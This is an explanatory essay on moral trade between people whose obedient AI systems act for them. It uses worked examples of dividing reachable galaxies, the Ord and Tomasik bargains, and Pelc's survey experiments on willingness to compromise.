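# Moral Trade and Compromise Between People Served by Aligned AI

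## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that, according to each person's view, makes the world better or their duties better met. For example, a vegetarian might give more to the world's poor on condition that a friend stops eating meat. Interest in the idea has grown with the prospect of very capable AI. Much AI safety research concerns how to build a system that does what the people it serves want. Even if that research succeeds, those people will still want different things, and their differences will matter much more once their AI systems can reshape whole planets. Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether such people could reach, by bargaining, a future that most of them rate highly.

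Suppose spacecraft can now reach other galaxies, and three people have to settle what happens to them. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 20 billion. Each of the three people has a capable AI system that obeys its owner. Marta wants a comfortable human life near home for herself and her neighbours. Idris wants as much happiness as possible to exist, anywhere and in any kind of mind. Wen wants nature left alone and counts every untouched galaxy as equally precious.

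Marta, Idris and Wen are each a principal, which is a person, group or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. Their systems are aligned, which here means only that each one faithfully pursues what its own principal wants, whatever that is. Many writers use "aligned" as praise for an AI with good values, but in this narrower sense a tyrant's obedient AI is aligned too. Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider the same arrangement in *Liberalism Forever*. They point out that richer people can in effect deploy more labour, and that the law can discipline such an AI by punishing the human whose interests it serves. They treat AIs with private goals as a separate problem that needs new legal rights and duties, and no such AI is a party in the case of Marta, Idris and Wen.

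### Two questions about one deal

Each principal rates futures on a scale where 100 is the best future that could realistically happen, in that principal's own view, and 0 is a future that contains nothing the principal wants. Gambles define the scores in between. For example, a score of 50 means that the principal would be indifferent between that future and a coin flip between a future scored 100 and one scored 0. The three scales share no unit, so a point for Marta can't be compared with a point for Wen.

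The question then has two parts. Starting from what each would get without a deal, would the principals and their AIs reach an agreement that most of them score at 50 or more? And would the resulting future be good? People who write about compromise easily confuse the two, but the answers can be very different. To see how, it helps to look first at what each principal gains from more resources.

Marta's values are satiable, which means a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost fully. Idris's values are linear, so twice the resources are always worth twice as much to him. Marta's scores below are invented, while Idris's come from dividing by 20 billion.

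| What the principal controls | Marta (satiable) | Idris (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the Milky Way | 90 | 0.0000000017 |
| All of the Milky Way | 99 | 0.000000005 |
| Half of all galaxies, including the Milky Way | 99.9 | 50 |
| All 20 billion galaxies | 100 | 100 |

Suppose Idris and Marta can each choose between half the galaxies for certain and a coin flip for all or none. Idris has no preference. Marta readily takes the certain half, since the other half would add only a tenth of a point and the flip might leave her with none. Wen values each untouched galaxy equally, so her values are linear like Idris's, but she wants the opposite of what he wants from a galaxy.

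Selfish values can be linear, though it is natural to assume that they are satiable and that altruistic values are linear. Someone might value two thousand blissful copies of themselves twice as much as one thousand, or might like owning galaxies as a collector likes owning coins. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, grants that self-interested wants usually weaken faster than altruistic ones as they are met.

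The principals' fallback, which economists call the disagreement point, is what they get if they reach no agreement. Suppose the fallback gives each of them a third of the Milky Way and a third of everything beyond it. This puts Marta at 90, and Idris and Wen at about 33 each. Marta has little use for distant galaxies, but as a precaution she would mine hers for reserves, which would ruin them for Wen and add no happiness for Idris. If Idris and Wen instead give Marta their shares of the Milky Way, and she leaves them everything beyond it to split, Marta rises to 99 and the others to about 50.

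That change is a Pareto improvement because at least one party ends up better off by its own standards and none ends up worse off. It is also a compromise because each party accepts less than everything it wanted in order to do better than it would alone. And it is what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a mixed moral trade, since Idris and Wen think it has made the world morally better, while Marta just lives more comfortably. In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord reserves "pure" for trades that both sides see as a moral gain.

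The arithmetic depends heavily on the fallback. If Marta would have left her distant galaxies alone, Wen would start at about 67, because two thirds of the cosmos would stay untouched without a deal. The same settlement would leave her 17 points worse off, so she would refuse it. Marta and Idris could also make a deal without her, in which he trades his part of the Milky Way for Marta's distant third. Both of them would gain, and Wen would drop to 33. So whether a bargain counts as a Pareto improvement depends on whose outcomes are counted and on what would have happened otherwise.

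The first deal, which all three accept, may not produce a good future. On an objective list theory, a good life needs things like knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure. Idris has filled his half of the cosmos with minds in constant bliss that know nothing and choose nothing, so if such a theory is correct, their lives contain almost nothing of value. Wen's half contains no lives at all. That leaves only Marta's one galaxy. Every principal gained from the deal, but on this theory the world it produced has a tiny fraction of the value it could have had.

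When Ord set out the idea, he wrote that a moral trade is only guaranteed to be an improvement according to the parties who make it. It may be worse according to people outside the deal, as Wen found. If there is an objectively correct moral view, the trade may also be worse according to that view, even if nobody holds it. Ord thought this was unlikely to happen often. Forethought similarly distinguishes between how much the correct view gains from trade and how good the world is, according to that view, after trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse ultimately care about how good the world is. They add that someone who is unsure which view is correct should also care how much most views gain, since any of them might be right.

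A reader who doubts that any moral view is correct can still ask the question by replacing the correct view with the one they would hold after careful thought. There would still be a gap between pleasing the bargainers and producing a good world.

### Why a good future might be a narrow target

Bargaining well is urgent only if many rich and peaceful futures fall well short of the best feasible one. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that they do. It defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly-great future as one with at least half of that value, counting extinction as zero. Wen, who would rate an empty universe very highly, would reject that zero point. The paper argues that only a narrow range of achievable futures is mostly great, and that people are unlikely to reach one without serious, coordinated efforts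 to bring about the best outcomes. Its test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live as they please on a restored Earth or beyond it, with no war and very little suffering among animals or machines. According to the paper, even that world could miss most of what was possible through a single mistake that its inhabitants never notice. It might be far too small, or its people might own digital minds as property when those minds deserved better, or hold a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. Ordinary prosperity would probably be enough if the range of mostly-great futures were broad, but if it is narrow, some people have to aim for it and bargain with those who don't.

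The essay supports this with a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The factors could include happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each factor still averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future falls to about 0.03. Only a quarter of futures score above 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If one factor is close to zero, so is the product, however high the others are. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression.

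They also check which kinds of moral view are easy to satisfy. Linear views are not. On such a view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would reach one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Settling more galaxies would not be enough either, because the best use of a galaxy is probably worth far more than nearly any other use. Views that cap value look easier to satisfy, since a modest civilisation might get close to the cap, but most of them turn out to be demanding for another reason. If a view adds up goods and bads separately and caps how much the goods can count, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars can fall below half of the best feasible value because it used one star's worth of resources for something bad. Forethought finds one family of views that is easy to satisfy. These views cap the value that humanity can add at a fairly low level and subtract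 bads from goods before applying the cap, but the two authors think they have serious problems.

In the online *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse cautions that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might score about that. Marta's galaxy could hold an immense number of good lives and still score close to zero.

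### Where the question came from

The idea that rivals over the long-term future might do better to compromise than to fight predates the present interest in AI. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems despite the suffering in them, racing animal welfarists to build the first artificial general intelligence. The winner would impose its values on everything within reach. He argued that both sides could expect more from a deal than from the race, and he credited Ord with a related proposal from 2008, that charities on opposite sides of a cause should redirect offsetting portions of their funds to something both support.

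In a 2015 paper in the journal *Ethics*, Ord named moral trade and defined it as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. If two charities swap a car for a website redesign because they have different needs, they are not engaged in moral trade, even if they disagree about ethics. Ord wrote about friends, voters and donors, who mostly have to rely on one another's word. His paper does not discuss AI.

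MacAskill and Moorhouse brought these ideas together in two essays in August 2025. *No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a mostly-great future to sailing for an uninhabited island, and concludes that the island is small and far away. *Convergence and Compromise* examines how we might still reach it. Most people might come to recognize what is right and want to pursue it, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think this unlikely, even with superintelligent advisers to help people reflect. Or there might be partial convergence, where a minority with some power comes to hold the right moral view, acts on it, and trades with everyone else. The minority can be very small, though MacAskill and Moorhouse set a floor of roughly one person in a million.

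Forethought calls partial convergence plus trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future if such a future is a narrow target, but says it works only under the right conditions. MacAskill had written in an earlier book that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of these considerations led him to raise his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and after working through them in more depth he settled on between 5 and 10 per cent.

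Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) starts from a society of a million people, each deciding what to do with a distant galaxy. Unlike Marta, Idris and Wen, these people may all care a little about some of the same things, and they might pool their resources to provide those things.

Goldstein and Salib dispute that the path is narrow. They argue that people who describe it that way give too little attention to markets and democratic government, which have steered liberal societies past predicted crises before. They also use a different standard from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who compare a future with the best feasible one. Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions are likely to produce the most value, and they would choose a liberal order that achieved only 10 per cent of what is physically possible if no other arrangement would do as well.

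## Why people with different values can gain from a deal

Two people can both gain from a trade when each gives up something that matters less to them than to the other. The case for bargaining over the long-term future applies this point to moral disagreement. It has four premises: the parties want different things, their wants differ in a way that leaves them something to exchange, they are willing to exchange it, and they keep their promises. If all four hold, the parties can reach an outcome that each prefers to what it would get without a deal.

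Broken promises can spoil any kind of trade, but moral trade differs from other kinds because the parties often think each other's values are wrong. It isn't obvious how much such people have to offer one another, or whether they would want to offer it.

### Ord's two bargains

In one of Ord's two cases, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of animals in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that work in poor countries. He thinks animals don't matter morally, and he eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to fight poverty, but she wouldn't give 1 per cent of her income for that cause alone. Without changing each other's moral views, they agree that she will give the 1 per cent for as long as he keeps to a vegetarian diet. Paul puts up with a small inconvenience, and several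 hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria pays a modest sum and roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents.

That deal is easy because Paul has no objection to vegetarian food. Rebecca and Christopher can also make a deal, even though they want opposite things. She plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity to fight a bill in Congress, and he plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. A colleague points out that the two gifts would cancel out. They both like Oxfam, whose work is unrelated to their disagreement, and would rather give it $2,000 than give $1,000 to each side, so they agree to redirect the money.

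They don't have to agree about how effective the two campaigns are. Suppose each thinks their own campaign gets twice as much done per dollar as the other. Cancelling both gifts then looks to each of them like losing $500 worth of progress for their own side. Since $2,000 goes to Oxfam in return, the deal still makes sense to anyone who thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. The planned gifts don't have to be the same size either. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, the two could cancel $1,000 each and he could send the other $9,000 to the gun control charity.

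People have made deals like these. *Ethics trading* (Kaufman, 2015) describes a friend of Kaufman's who went vegan for the sake of animals and missed cheese. Kaufman sometimes passes up meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in return the friend eats some cheese. In the 2000 US presidential election, thousands of people used websites to swap votes. A Nader supporter in a closely fought state would vote for Al Gore, and in exchange a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Ralph Nader, a third-party candidate. A federal appeals court later found the practice lawful.

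The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc thinks such deals could turn political division into a source of mutual gain. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc 2025) sets out a theory of these deals and tests how people react to them. Some of his examples involve governments, such as a 1987 deal in which Conservation International, an environmental charity, bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and Bolivia set up protected areas in the Amazon in return. Pelc reports that more than 140 similar swaps have followed.

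When no ordinary exchange would please both sides, they can often still find a deal by adding something to it. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would get much more done as a team, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own project than help with the other's, so neither will volunteer to help. With invented numbers, each scores 10 by working alone, while teaming up gives 22 to the person whose project it is and 9 to the helper. If they flip a coin to choose the project, each can expect 15.5, so both should agree to flip. If the same choice comes up every week, they can take turns instead. Or the person whose project is chosen can redirect some of their charitable giving to a cause the helper picks.

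Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains as large as those from ordinary trade, which made cities and modern technology possible. One obstacle is that each party has to believe that the other wouldn't do their part without the deal. Victoria gains nothing from the deal if Paul was about to give up meat anyway. But the possible gains look much larger when the parties are dividing up galaxies.

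### What would still be worth trading

Very rich people with superintelligent advisers may still have reasons to trade, although Forethought says one of those reasons will weaken. Investors often buy and sell because they expect different things to happen, and good enough advice would narrow those differences. But the same advice need not bring people's values together. Today, people with very different ideals agree that health and wealth are important, because both help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants may start to build very different lives.

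Forethought lists several differences that would keep creating gains from trade. People may want different natural resources. One group might want rocky planets at a habitable distance from a star, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. People may also care about different places. Someone attached to our own solar system would happily trade a distant galaxy for a nearby star, and someone who cares only about quantity would gladly accept.

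People may differ in how patient they are. Suppose someone values a benefit 1 per cent less for each year they have to wait. They would value something that arrives in a thousand years at about 0.004 per cent of the same thing today. Galaxies are typically millions of light years apart, so this person would sell almost any claim outside our own galaxy for a little more now, and a patient buyer would lose almost nothing by waiting.

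Attitudes to risk may differ too. Even a very advanced society might not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group could trade its claim to that galaxy to a group that doesn't mind risk, in exchange for a smaller but certain claim.

In each of these cases, the parties divide things up so that each gets the part it cares about most. They can also share a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores well on two or more value systems at once. Suppose a hedonist, who cares only about bliss, and someone who cares mainly about wisdom each control half of a galaxy. If each fills their own half, each gets 50 per cent of what the whole galaxy could give them. Forethought suggests that they might instead fill the galaxy with a single society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If its members have 80 per cent as much bliss as they would in a society built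 only for bliss, and 80 per cent as much wisdom as in one built only for wisdom, both parties rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Both gain whenever the shared society gives each more than half of what the whole galaxy could, though such overlaps may be rare between two linear views that each value only very specific things.

If two parties' values don't overlap at all, they may have nothing to gain from a deal. Tomasik imagines one party that wants as many paperclips as possible and another that wants as many staples as possible, with the first twice as likely to win a fight for the cosmos. If they agree to split the resources two thirds to one third, each gets what it could have expected from the fight. But if a staple could be designed to hold a paperclip inside it, the staple-maker could offer to use that design in return for more than a third of the resources, and both parties could gain.

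### Dividing the reachable galaxies

The largest gains come when one party would be satisfied with a limited amount of nearby resources and the other values each additional resource as much as the last. Forethought imagines a society in which most people have common-sense moral views and would be content with a utopia that fills the Milky Way. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Marta and Idris could make the same deal if Wen were not there to object.

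How much Idris gives up depends on how the Milky Way compares with everything else in reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe we could still affect. Because space is expanding, light leaving here today will never reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light years away. The parties are dividing the 20 billion galaxies within that distance. Most are smaller than ours, so together they give off only about a billion times as much light as the Milky Way. By leaving the Milky Way to Marta, Idris loses one part in 20 billion if he counts galaxies and one part in a billion if he counts starlight. Even if he counts starlight, he scores 99.9999999 out of 100, and Marta gets the 99 that the whole Milky Way was worth to her.

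Ord also estimates that the reachable region shrinks by about one part in 5 billion every year, so Idris loses about as much by giving up the Milky Way as by setting out five years late. Idris would lose little even with slower ships. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only about a thousandth as much matter, so the Milky Way would be about a millionth of the total, and Idris would still score 99.9999.

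Marta's side might ask for more than one galaxy. Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 others in the Local Group, and over time they will merge. If Marta's side took the whole group, Idris would lose 55 galaxies out of 20 billion. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will cut the Local Group off from everything else, so neither side will be able to reach the other. All these estimates assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, and Ord notes that they would need redoing if it doesn't.

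The deal is even easier for people who care more about the next thousand years than about the distant future. Reaching half of the galaxies on offer would take about 30 billion years even at the speed of light, so these people have a strong reason to let Idris have the galaxies.

### Racing or bargaining

So far the parties have held shares they could trade. Tomasik considers deep ecologists and animal welfarists who hold nothing yet and are racing to control everything. Each side has an even chance of winning. Winning is worth 100 to either side and losing is worth 0, so each side's expected value is 50.

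The welfarists could propose removing 60 per cent of the wild animals that suffer, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They could keep some of every species and add lifelike robot animals for people who enjoy watching wildlife. If the ecologists consider this outcome 60 per cent as good as total victory, each side gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50 from racing. The deal works because extra control matters less to a side the more it already has, so each can give up the part it values least.

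Tomasik illustrates a bargain between unequal sides with a curve on which a welfarist score of *x* leaves the ecologists with 100 − *x*²/100. He supposes that the welfarists have only a 20 per cent chance of winning and applies a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The welfarists end up with 34 where they expected 20, and the ecologists with about 88 where they expected 80. The weaker side gains more but still gets much less than the stronger side. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect power and that this offends our sense of fairness. He adds that neither side has to care about the other's values for the bargain to work.

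His argument also shows how a small minority could do very well. People with satiable values have a lot to lose in a race and little to gain from winning more than they need, so a settlement works like insurance for them. Suppose Marta now represents a large majority, and Idris has only a small chance of beating her in a race for everything. Her scores for different holdings are the same as before.

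| Idris's chance of winning | Marta's expected score from racing | What she needs to match it | Idris's expected score from racing | Idris's score if he keeps the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | The Milky Way | 1 | Almost 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9 | Half of all galaxies, including the Milky Way | 0.1 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9999 | At most 99.95% of all galaxies | 0.0001 | At least 0.05 |

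Idris would need to offer only a few more galaxies than the table shows to leave Marta better off. The last row assumes that each additional galaxy is worth no more to Marta than the one before. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning the race, Idris can keep almost everything. With a one-in-a-million chance, he may get hundreds of times what he could expect from racing and still have almost nothing. The outcome depends mostly on how much Marta cares about the last fraction of a point. If she would score 99.9999 with the Milky Way alone, Idris could have nearly everything even with a one-in-a-million chance.

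He would also have to share the distant galaxies with anyone else who had linear values and wanted them. The majority might also not have a race to fear. If it already owned 99 per cent of everything, it would start above 99.9, and Idris would have to offer it something it wanted more than spare galaxies. Forethought compares this kind of trade to a multi-millionaire buying up most of the world's Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait on them. He controls a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but most owners would rather have his money than their coins. Similarly, a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds might get its way if the majority doesn't care much and the improvements take few resources.

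Some parties should refuse to settle. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give this agent a quarter of the value of having all of it, while a 50% chance of getting all of it has an expected value of half, so the agent should gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

### Whether people would make the deal

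These gains depend on people being willing to bargain over moral matters, which many moral theories seem to discourage. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have the least difficulty, since they don't mind who brings about a good result. Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when the results would be good, so they recognise side constraints, which are limits on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Ord agrees that nobody can accept a deal that requires them to break their own side constraints, but points out that none of his examples require this.

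A deontologist might still have less interest in trading. A vegetarian who thinks it wrong to eat meat may care much more about not eating it herself than about what her friends eat. But if her reason is that animals suffer, Ord thinks she must see at least some value in other people causing less suffering. She might also object that Paul's vegetarianism has no moral worth if he does it as part of a bargain. Ord replies that society often gives people non-moral reasons to behave well, such as the threat of prison for murder, and that few of us think this pointless when it works.

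Ord even thinks strict rules can make trade easier. A person who would never break a promise makes a reliable partner, while under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal if that has better results and nobody will find out. Virtue ethics, which is about good character, gives a different reason to trade. Aristotle thought people become just or brave by acting that way, even if they start for the wrong reasons. Paul might come to feel compassion for animals after years of not eating them.

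These replies show that people can trade without violating most moral theories, but they might still dislike the idea. Pelc thinks moral preferences differ from tastes. If I like raspberries and you like blueberries, I should be glad that we differ, because we can swap and I face less competition for raspberries. But moral preferences are partly about what other people believe and do. Victoria would rather Paul already cared about animals than have to pay him to act as if he did. On this view, trade only partly makes up for a disagreement that both sides would prefer not to have.

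Pelc uses this to decide what counts as a moral trade. When a Jewish and a Christian colleague swap shifts so that each can keep their own holy days, he calls it ordinary trade, because neither cares what the other does on those days. Ord's wider definition includes cases in which two people have different duties because of who they are, so it would probably include the swapped shifts. Much of the galaxy deal is like the swapped shifts, and it works much more smoothly if Marta doesn't mind what Idris does far away.

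In 2024, Pelc ran two survey experiments on how people react to a moral trade. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined having $100 to give to a political cause and meeting Taylor, who planned to give $100 to the opposing cause. In this scenario, a friend suggests that both give the money to a charity they like, such as a children's hospital. Pelc offered half of the respondents a deal between Democrats and Republicans and the other half a deal between opponents and supporters of abortion rights. In the party version, 86.2 per cent said they would agree, compared with 73 per cent in the abortion version.

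Pelc ran the second experiment in the last days of the presidential campaign, with 2,139 people who all identified as Democrats or Republicans. The shared cause was now public parks, which he expected people to be less enthusiastic about, but 83 per cent still said they would take the deal. The figure was 78 per cent among strong partisans and 88 per cent among moderate ones.

Pelc's equations suggest that the reason is the risk of cheating rather than the value of the deal. In his model, each donor cares about the gap between the two parties' funding, and strong partisans care about it more. If both donors keep the deal, the gap is the same as it would have been without one, and the shared charity gains $200, which is as good for a strong partisan as for a moderate. But a strong partisan has more to gain from cheating and more to lose if the other side cheats. Distrust was also the most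 common objection in the first experiment. In the party version, 305 of 1,122 people chose it as their main concern.

Moral objections mattered more when the subject was abortion. 189 people said that nobody should make deals based on political or moral beliefs, and another 140 said that they would be betraying their own beliefs. Together they outnumbered the 256 who distrusted Taylor. Pelc also told some respondents about vote trading in Congress, hoping to make the idea seem normal, but this made them less willing to agree, especially those who leaned towards deontology.

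The surveys show that most people aren't repelled by the idea, but they are weak evidence of what people would do, because the money was imaginary and the deal didn't require anyone to do anything they thought wrong. Real attempts have had little success. A website called Repledge was meant to match Democratic and Republican donations in 2012 and send the money to charity, but it never made a match. Ord suspected that legal doubts were the cause, while Pelc reports that the election regulator eventually approved the scheme and that its founder ran out of money.

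Psychologists have studied the reluctance more directly. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues use the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing something sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In experiments published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a large sum on saving one child. They disapproved of him for thinking it over at length, even if he chose to save the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

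What the parties offer may matter as much as how much they offer. Tomasik notes that offering people money for a sacred value tends to make them more stubborn, while they are more open to giving up one sacred value for another. Victoria and Paul's deal is of the second kind, since each gives something for a moral cause. People like Wen might refuse cash for nature reserves but accept an offer to protect other reserves. Rules can also help. *The Morality of Market Exchanges* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2026) reviews attitudes to contested practices such as raising prices in an emergency. Support depended partly on whether institutions could decide who gets paid separately from who gets the goods.

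People sometimes have good moral reasons to refuse a deal. In his 2010 book *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, the philosopher Avishai Margalit argues that people should usually be ready to compromise for the sake of peace, but never by helping to set up or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation. One of his examples is the accommodation of slavery in the US Constitution. The people who suffer under a rotten compromise are usually not the ones who negotiated it. If Idris wanted to fill his galaxies with tortured minds, Marta could not excuse her part in the deal by pointing out that both of them gained.

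Refusing might make things worse, since a race would give Idris a chance of winning every galaxy, but Margalit holds that some agreements are wrong even so. A more promising response is to change the agreement. Marta could make a ban on cruelty a condition of any deal, and Idris would accept it if he cared only a little about cruelty. If cruelty is what he wants most, Margalit would have Marta walk away.

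People may also object to conduct that harms nobody. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that such preferences can make personal liberty conflict with mutual gain. In his example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and his second choice is to read it himself. If each decides what he reads, the lewd man reads the book, but both would prefer the prude to read it. Sen proved that no general rule for making social choices can always give at least two people the final say over some private matter of their own and also never choose an option when everyone prefers another.

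The two men could make a moral trade by signing a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd man leaves it alone. Some of Sen's critics argued that such a contract solves the problem, because the right to choose what you read includes the right to bargain that choice away. But enforcing the contract would mean checking what each man reads at home. Sen hoped that people would come to respect one another's private choices, which would give them less reason to sign.

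Preferences of this kind make it harder for Marta and Idris to reach a deal. Suppose that, in the race where Idris has one chance in a hundred, Marta is so disturbed by his blissful, ignorant minds that their existence anywhere lowers her score by 10 points. A deal that gives her only the Milky Way now leaves her with 89 points, so she would rather race, with an expected score of 99. Idris can still get her to agree by filling his galaxies with minds that are happy but also know things and make their own choices. Even if he gets only half as much happiness from each galaxy, he ends up with about 50 points, compared with an expected score of 1 from racing.

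## Values that always want more resources

The deal between Marta and Idris works because one galaxy is nearly enough for her. If most people are like Idris and always have a use for another galaxy, he will find few sellers. So the gains from trade depend a great deal on what people want once they are very rich.

### What the very rich would spend on

Forethought expects that after very advanced AI, the people who make society's decisions will be millions or even billions of times richer than we are. To show how this could change their spending, Forethought imagines someone who spends money only on basics, such as food, shelter and luxuries, and on copies of themselves. Spending *x* dollars on basics gives them a satisfaction of √*x*, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Every dollar spent on copies adds 0.025, however many copies already exist. The next dollar of basics adds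 1/(2√*x*), which is more than 0.025 until *x* reaches 400. Someone with $400 therefore buys only basics. Someone with $10,000 spends 4 per cent of it on basics, and someone with $100 trillion still spends $400 on them and puts the rest into copies.

A weaker linear desire would dominate spending almost as completely. If each dollar of copies gave only 0.0025, the person would spend $40,000 on basics before buying any copies, but a billionaire would still spend more than 99.99 per cent on copies. Some people see this as a reason to expect generosity. Most people care at least a little about making the world better, and as they get richer, that desire usually weakens more slowly than the desire for a comfortable life. Once comfort costs a tiny share of their wealth, even a weak desire to do good could lead them to spend nearly all the rest on it.

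Forethought agrees that most resources will go to the wants that fade slowest, but doubts that these will be wishes to do good. Suppose someone gets 0.025 units of utility from each dollar spent on copies and 0.024 from each dollar spent helping others. Both wants are linear, but this person will never spend anything on other people, however rich they become. Many other linear wants have nothing to do with helping anyone. People might want more and more shrines to their own image, or pursue an ideology they never question on the same scale. Petra, for example, is a principal who wants as many monuments to her family as possible and doesn't mind that nobody will ever visit most of them.

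Today's billionaires give away only a small part of what they earn. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. They give about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. The giving figure is rough. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and Forethought assumes that billionaires gave about a quarter of this because they hold about a quarter of the group's wealth.

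This is weak evidence. Billionaires reinvest most of their income, and Forethought thinks gifts may make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. Someone who reinvests may plan to give the money away later, or may just like owning more. The figures don't distinguish between these motives, and the difference matters a lot here because a taste for ownership could be linear in resources. Billionaires also can't yet buy copies of themselves or galaxy-sized monuments, and they might give less if they could.

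Some people may not let any single want take over their budget. When people learn that certain charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely start giving a much larger share of their income. Forethought suggests that they may be spending fixed shares, as if two parts of the same person had bargained over the budget. Suppose one part gets √*x* from spending *x* dollars privately, the other gets √*g* from giving away *g* dollars, and they choose the split that maximizes the product of the two, as in Nash's rule. They will split any budget in half, whether it is $1,000 or $1 trillion. If instead the giving part gets *g* and the private part gets the logarithm of 1 + *x*, private spending takes about 16 per cent of $1,000 and about 5 per cent of $1 billion. This person gives a larger share as they get richer, but the share rises slowly.

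Careful thought might also lead people towards linear values. Many people think that the value of helping someone today shouldn't depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies. According to Forethought, the only theories of population ethics that fit this view and meet some standard technical conditions are linear in the number of people at a given level of wellbeing.

Even someone who thinks each addition to the total good in the universe matters less than the last may have to act as if their values were linear. If the universe is very large, it probably already contains far more good than we could add. Suppose value grows with the square root of the total, and the rest of the universe contains a million times as much good as we could create. The second half of what we create would then be worth about one part in four million less than the first half.

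People with linear values would also tend to end up owning more than others. Forethought expects people who value additional resources less as they gain more, like Marta, to sell most of their distant resources to people with linear values. People who don't discount the future are also likely to save more, so their share of wealth should grow, unless the big decisions come too soon for saving to make much difference. Petra would benefit from this just as much as Idris.

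### Two buyers and no seller

Suppose Marta and everyone like her have sold their distant galaxies, and Idris and Petra now each own half of them. Each would like the other's half, but Idris has nothing to offer Petra except galaxies, and each one he gives her lowers his score by as much as it raises hers. Their scores add up to 100 however they divide the galaxies, whereas Idris and Marta could both score above 99.

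Idris and Petra also lack the differences that give other people reasons to trade. Neither cares where a galaxy is or how long it takes to reach. They also don't mind risk, so they wouldn't value a settlement as insurance the way people like Marta do. They would gain from it only by avoiding any losses from a fight. Forethought thinks mutual gains are especially unlikely when most people's values are linear and don't discount the future.

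Some trades would still work. Suppose half the galaxies are better for building monuments, half are better for running blissful minds, and each owner gets twice as much value from the kind that suits them. If Idris and Petra each hold half of both kinds, they each score 50. If they trade so that each holds only the kind that suits them, they each score 67.

People who want to outdo each other can also gain by agreeing to compete less. If Petra only wanted her family to have more monuments than another family, both families could build half as many, and the one with more would still have more. They could use the spare galaxies for something else.

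### How much a hybrid good can add

Petra and Idris might do better by finding one use of a galaxy that they both like. For example, she could build her monuments out of computers that run his blissful minds. The monuments would probably be less grand, and the minds less blissful, than each would like, so whether they do better depends on how much each of them would lose.

Suppose each of *n* parties owns one unit of resources. A unit spent on a party's own ideal use is worth 1 to that party and 0 to everyone else. A unit spent on the hybrid good is worth *h* to every party, where *h* is between 0 and 1. Without a deal, each party gets 1. If they put all *n* units into the hybrid, each gets *n* × *h*, so pooling is better for each party only if *h* is more than 1/*n*.

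For two equal parties to gain from a hybrid, *h* has to be more than a half. In the example of the shared society that was both blissful and wise, *h* was 0.8, so each party got 1.6 times what it would have had alone. In Tomasik's settlement between ecologists and animal welfarists, which each side rated at 60, *h* was 0.6, so each side got 1.2 times as much. Even a perfect hybrid would only double what two equal parties get. As Forethought points out, a hundredfold gain would take a hundred value systems and a hybrid that was nearly ideal for all of them.

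Adding parties lowers the *h* above which they would all gain from a hybrid, to 0.01 for a hundred parties. But each new party also brings new demands. Suppose each one reduces the hybrid's remaining value to everyone by a fifth.

| Number of parties | Value of the hybrid to each (*h*) | What each gets, compared with going alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 4 | 0.51 | 2.0 times |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.0 times |
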